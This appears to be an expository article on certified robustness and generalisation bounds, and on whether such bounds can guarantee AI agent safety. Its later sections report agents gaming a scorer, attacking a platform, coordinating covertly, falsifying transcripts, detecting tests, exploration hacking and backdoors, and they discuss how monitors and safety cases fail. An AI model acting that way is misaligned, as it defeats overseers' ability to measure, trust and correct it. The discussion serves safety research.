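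Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so users count the network's votes on noisy copies of the input and take a Clopper-Pearson lower limit, as for test data. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer and the confidence parameter is 0.001, the radius is 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies raise it only to 3.8σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original 2019 procedure used up to 100,000 copies per image, which amounts to over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 ImageNet images. At a confidence parameter of 0.001, up to 50 of those certificates could be invalid on average.

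### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. For Lipschitz networks, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reported record results with networks of up to two billion parameters. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reported records for smoothing. They passed each noisy image through a denoising network and trained the classifier on the cases where denoising went most badly wrong. Distances in the table assume colour values between 0 and 1:

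| Certificate | Dataset | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Lipschitz | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 1 | 79% | 64% |
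| Smoothing | ImageNet | 3 | 68% | 29% |

Smoothing does far better on ImageNet at a radius of 1, but Hedayatnia and colleagues measured it on only 100 images. Given its score of 64% on those images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true figure at no less than about 52%, with 95% confidence. The Lipschitz networks also lose a lot of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, where an unrestricted network such as BiT reached 86%.

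Neither formula contains the number of parameters or training examples, so overparameterisation does not make these certificates vacuous. When Hu and colleagues made their networks wider or deeper, certified accuracy on ImageNet mostly rose. On the smaller datasets, it fell as the networks grew further, until they added artificially generated training images.

### Learning to be robust

A certified radius applies to one input. A developer can use a held-out test set to estimate how often new inputs will have one. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a certified accuracy of 55.8% implies, with 95% confidence, a true certified accuracy of at least 54.6%, if the test images were not used in building the model.

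Guaranteeing robustness from the training data is harder. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) studied the robust error, which is the probability that a classifier mislabels a new example or some allowed change to it. They found that a learner that must choose its classifier from a given class can fail even when that class has a VC dimension of 1.

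An example with 3n points shows why. Each point is surrounded by a small ball of allowed changes, and the balls don't overlap. For every choice of n balls, the class has a classifier that labels everything "plus" except one point in each of those balls, and no two classifiers label the same point "minus". The class can't shatter two points, because it would need one classifier that labels both "minus" and another that labels just one of them "minus", and these would share a "minus" point.

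Now suppose that the right answer is always "plus" and that only 2n of the 3n points occur. One classifier has all its flaws around the n points that never occur, so its robust error is zero. But a learner with n examples cannot tell which of the points it hasn't seen can occur. If the 2n points are picked at random, the classifier it chooses has an expected robust error of at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues combined such examples into one class for which no sample size is enough.

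A majority vote among three of these classifiers avoids the problem. At most one of them is wrong at any point, so the vote is "plus" everywhere, although no single classifier in the class is "plus" everywhere. Montasser and colleagues proved that a suitable majority vote works for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of allowed changes.

If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, the guarantee requires on the order of h·h*/ε examples, ignoring logarithms. Here h is the VC dimension, and h* is the VC dimension after swapping the roles of inputs and classifiers. For linear classifiers h* is proportional to h, so h = 101 and ε = 5% require roughly 200,000 examples, ignoring constants. For other classes h* can be almost 2^(h+1), which raises the figure to about 10^34. Neither bound is useful for an overparameterised network whose VC dimension is in the millions.

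### Wide margins without robustness

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer can be non-robust, even though gradient descent tends towards large margins.

Suppose there are 3,333 training inputs with 10,000 measurements each. The inputs are perpendicular to each other and have length 100, and half have each label. A robust network exists, with one hidden unit per training input that responds only near that input. Flipping its answer on any training input requires changing the input by almost 25. Gradient descent with very small steps instead approaches a network whose answers can be flipped by input changes of order √(10,000/3,333), or about 1.7. That is also the margin of a linear support vector machine on the same data, so apart from a constant factor the network is no more robust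 than a linear classifier.

Gradient descent favours a large score gap relative to the size of all the weights. It therefore favours sharing a few units among all the examples, which can produce the required scores with much smaller weights than a separate unit for each example. But sharing also lets an attacker change all the scores at once. The attacker sums the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and scales the result down to a small length. Subtracting this vector from any positive training example, or adding it to any negative one, flips the answer. The vector depends only on the data, so it works on networks of any width.

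The theorem covers only training inputs, and the training set must be small compared with the number of measurements. Vardi and colleagues extended it to larger sets in which few examples lie exactly at the margin. In their experiments, the same change flipped the predicted labels of almost all the training examples, even when examples far outnumbered measurements.

Spencer Frei and colleagues reached a similar result for new inputs in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). They studied data that form well-separated clusters. On such data, gradient descent finds networks that are accurate on new examples, even when heavily overparameterised, but small changes to the inputs can make these networks misclassify them. Networks that are robust to such changes also exist.

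### Stable answers that are wrong

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. The earlier support vector machine, trained only on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), classified by the sum of the coordinates. It classifies (3, −1) as "plus", with a certified radius of 1.4. If the second coordinate determines the right answer, that point should be "minus", and the machine is wrong at every point within a distance of 1. Certified accuracy excludes such errors, but calculating it requires labelled test images. In use there are no labels to distinguish a certified wrong answer from a certified right one.

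The software that calculates the radius can also be wrong. Some programs estimate a layer's spectral norm by a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm and makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that researchers who formally checked one certifier found exploitable flaws in it. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although nearly all of them had adversarial examples within that distance.

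Even a valid ball may be too small to contain the changes that matter. Raising every colour value by one of 255 brightness levels moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.22 and a standard 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image by 1.5. The Lipschitz certificates at radii of 0.14 and 1 are too small to cover even this change. Brightening the ImageNet image by a tenth of the full range moves it by 39, which is 13 times the largest radius in the table, but a person would still recognise everything in it.

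## Can such bounds rule out dangerous behaviour in general-purpose AI systems?

A language-model agent can use tools to run programs, browse websites and send messages for hours or days. We can apply a generalisation bound to such an agent by treating each complete run as one example and scoring it 1 if the agent did something dangerous and 0 if not. The guarantee must meet the same four requirements as for any other system: a failure rate low enough for the stakes, validity on the inputs the agent receives in use, protection against the worst input, and a loss that measures the relevant harm. All four are harder to meet for an agent than for a classifier of digits or X-rays.

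Scoring single actions instead of whole runs would understate the risk. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and a run takes 1,000 actions, up to 10% of runs contain a dangerous action.

### What one failure in 10,000 allows

Suppose a developer observes 30,000 independent runs without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Over 100 million uses, that rate would allow an expected 10,000 failures. To limit the expected number to one, the developer would need about 300 million runs without a failure, three times the number of uses in deployment.

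Whether 10,000 failures are acceptable depends on whether people can recover from each one. If each failure is a faulty database query that a programmer repairs in ten minutes, the repairs take about 1,700 hours in total, or 0.06 seconds per use. But if one failure in 1,000 does something nobody can undo, the same bound allows ten such events.

A bound on the average failure rate also doesn't limit how many failures happen at once. Staff can handle 27 failures a day for a year and correct the cause after the first few. But all copies of a model share the same weights, so one trigger that reaches many copies at once could cause thousands of failures in an hour.

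A bound on the average error rate also gives little protection against people who look for failures. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 leads to a dangerous answer, a program that tries 10,000 random ones will find at least one failure with probability 63%, and a targeted search will usually be faster. A certified radius, the distance within which changes to an input provably don't change the model's output, is of little use here, because adding the word "not" barely changes a text but can reverse its meaning.

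### The loss is not the harm

The existing bounds for language models limit next-token error or the share of answers that pass a check. An incident in July 2026 showed that such a score can fail to measure harm. OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks when some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, many of the agents involved had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

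The scorer records a success when an agent fools it. A bound on task reward would therefore have improved as the cheating spread, while remaining valid.

A developer could instead have a person or another model read the record of each run and score the harm. The bound then limits the harm the judge reports. If the judge misses half the dangerous runs, the true rate is twice the reported one. The records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. These transcripts came from agents that had taken part in the unauthorised communication, so 7% is not an estimate for agents in general.

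Such behaviour is not limited to one company or one test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes an earlier METR report, from May 2026, on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. These incidents show that the problem exists, but estimating how common it is would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

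### The system changes its own inputs

An i.i.d. bound assumes a fixed input distribution, but an agent's next input often depends on its last action. The agent reads files it has edited and receives replies to messages it has sent. Users also adapt by giving a better agent harder tasks or sharing prompts that get around its restrictions.

Even perfectly accurate forecasts can influence the outcome they predict. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a point that moves left or right at random and a system that forecasts each step. If the system announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the point will move right, that becomes the true probability. After 100 steps, the point will be about 50 places to the right if the system always announces 3/4, and about 50 places to the left if it always announces 1/4. Both forecasts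 are correct, so a bound on forecasting error can't distinguish between them, although they lead to opposite outcomes.

Runs can also influence each other. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. If 1,200 isolated runs pass a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.25% on the failure rate. If the runs all pass or fail together, they count as one observation, and the upper limit is 95%. Real dependence lies between these extremes, but an engineer who doesn't know about the message board can't tell where.

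The token-level bounds for language models hold even when tokens depend on one another, but they cover only contexts that occurred in the sample, and an agent's actions can lead to new ones.

### When a model recognises the test

A bound calculated from test runs assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model behaves safely whenever it detects a test, and it detects 99% of them. Then only 300 of 30,000 clean test runs are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the model detects every test, clean runs can't bound its failure rate in use, however many there are.

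If a model can recognise tests, there is a distribution shift between test inputs and real ones. Because the model can tell them apart, the distance between the two distributions is large in Ben-David and colleagues' theory, even if the model's developers see no difference.

Evidence is growing that models do this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, reported that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to this suspicion, misbehaviour became more common in some tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

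Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. The size and direction of the effect on compliance with harmful requests differed between models. A developer therefore cannot assume that models always behave better in tests, and no single correction factor would work for all of them.

Models can also adapt to checks that don't exist. METR found that the agents in the July incident expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and researched ways to remove evidence of cheating from them. OpenAI had not implemented that check. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the broader criticism that AI oversight relies on benchmarks although models have learned to "perform for the test".

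Better tests may be harder for a model to distinguish from real use, but testing has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can give it behaviour that no feasible test detects.

### Low average error with continued training

One response is to accept that a bound limits only average error, and to use the system only where that is enough. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for the UK AI Security Institute in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is for an agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. Staff send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive a research paper, and then reset the data centre.

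The agent learns through debate. One copy of the model breaks its answer into smaller claims, another copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulated human judge helps decide the reward. The rules are meant to make honest answers the best strategy for both copies. If training gets close to the point where neither copy could gain by changing its strategy, the share of wrong answers should be at most a small ε.

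Buhl and colleagues don't try to prove that this error rate carries over to new inputs. The developers instead keep scoring the agent's answers and actions by debate while it is in use, and retrain it after every k decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost and T the number of decisions. Ignoring constants, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most about

ρk√T + ρεT.

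The first term covers the time it takes to adapt when inputs change, and the second covers the errors that remain. With k = 100, ε = 0.1% and 100 million decisions, the terms are 1,000,000ρ and 100,000ρ. The average loss per decision is about 1% of ρ. That may be fine if ρ is an hour of wasted work, but not if it is an irreversible catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues agree that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, because developers can't correct an error by retraining after the damage is done.

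The argument that the research setting is tolerant enough is that sabotaging a paper would take some minimum number of bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many in one run. An average error rate only weakly supports the second claim. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and sabotage takes 100 bad ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, the agent takes ten bad actions per run on average. If errors are independent, 100 in one run is practically impossible. But an agent could have the same average by taking 100 bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop runs from coordinating, but the message board of July 2026 shows that isolation can fail.

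The most serious gap is what Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Achieving a low error rate and keeping it low in use both depend on training being able to find better behaviour, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Buhl and colleagues call the overall argument "not strong with current techniques".

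*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally that alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, which starts from the setting and includes training during use. But the sketch identifies three threats (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre) and works through only the first.

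### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes not relying on samples of behaviour. Its programme has three parts: a mathematical model of how the world responds to the AI system, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a forbidden outcome is below one in a million.

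A proof can cover every input that the world model allows, including the worst, and it holds even if the AI system can recognise a test. But it depends on the world model generalising correctly to situations that nobody has observed. If there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, then proving that the risk is at most one in a million when the world model is right limits the overall risk only to about 1%.

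Andrew Dickson's main criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs are about symbols, and that for threats involving people or biology we lack models and measurements accurate enough to give strong guarantees about the real world. The objection is much weaker for software, because engineers can describe exactly which files a program may open. A proof that an agent can't open other files is valuable even without a model of society, though it doesn't cover what the agent might persuade a person to do.

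### Bounds on harm under uncertainty

Yoshua Bengio, who was also a proponent of guaranteed-safe AI, has worked on bounds that allow for an uncertain world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues considered a guard that keeps many theories of the world and blocks an action if a plausible theory predicts too much harm.

We can derive a bound of this kind in a few steps. Give each theory a weight before seeing any data, with the weights summing to 1, and update the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose one theory, τ*, is true and starts with weight P(τ*). Compare the probability that all the theories together, averaged by their initial weights, gave to the observed data with the probability that τ* gave to them. This ratio starts at 1 and, if τ* is true, its expected value never rises. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches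 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of τ* never falls below δP(τ*), and

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory with weight at least δP(τ*).

The weights serve the same purpose as in a description-length bound, but the data don't need to be i.i.d. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, the guard must consider every theory whose current weight is at least 1 in 100,000.

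The main objection is that the true theory, or one close enough to it, must be on the list. Its initial weight is also unknown, so someone has to guess how low the cut-off should be. A lower cut-off is safer, but it can let a single pessimistic theory that the data haven't yet ruled out block a useful action. Finding the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible may also be computationally very hard.

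In practice a neural network would have to approximate these calculations, and that network might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues address this risk in their 2026 paper with a predictor that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it learns to explain what people write rather than imitate it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so they call the predictor disinterested. A guardrail then uses the predictor's estimates to withhold outputs that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

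A predictor counts as dangerous if the guarded system would still raise that risk above a set limit. For the harms they consider, it would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way, usually over many queries. To bound the chance of this, they group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then

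probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over bands is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

This resembles a PAC-Bayes bound, which also compares the distribution of models after training with one fixed beforehand. An engineer can calculate a PAC-Bayes penalty, but Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Random weights almost never give an accurate predictor, so one can't estimate R for the low-loss bands by drawing random networks. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim would remain unproven if a search found none.

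They support a small R with the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If each error has a probability of 1% and the errors are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They say this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if a single flaw, such as a failure to notice slow harm, causes all 10,000 errors, their joint probability is the probability of that flaw, which could be 1%. Learned errors often have common causes, so this is probably the strongest objection to the argument.

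The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, rather than by what is true. It therefore doesn't require assuming that the data represent future conditions, but the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

### A call for more mathematics

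In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) argued in November that a rigorous understanding of the foundations of AI requires mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026, considers AI safety the most important issue of our time and is leaving the University of Toronto to join OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*.

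To turn such bounds into a safety guarantee, mathematicians would need definitions that capture the harms people care about and assumptions that engineers can check on a real system. The best objection to this approach is that mathematical rigour supplies neither. Gastpar and colleagues' theorems imply that no bound for overparameterised models can be tight for every task and algorithm, so a better theorem will have to assume more about the data or the training method.

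Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, describes theorems for inferring facts about an agent's internal workings from its average performance. Suppose two situations look identical, but earlier events make different bets sensible in each. An agent that has forgotten those events must bet badly in at least one of them. An agent that does nearly as well as possible on average over a suitable set of such tasks must therefore have a memory that preserves most of the distinctions that matter for them. But as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes internal states that the tasks never test.
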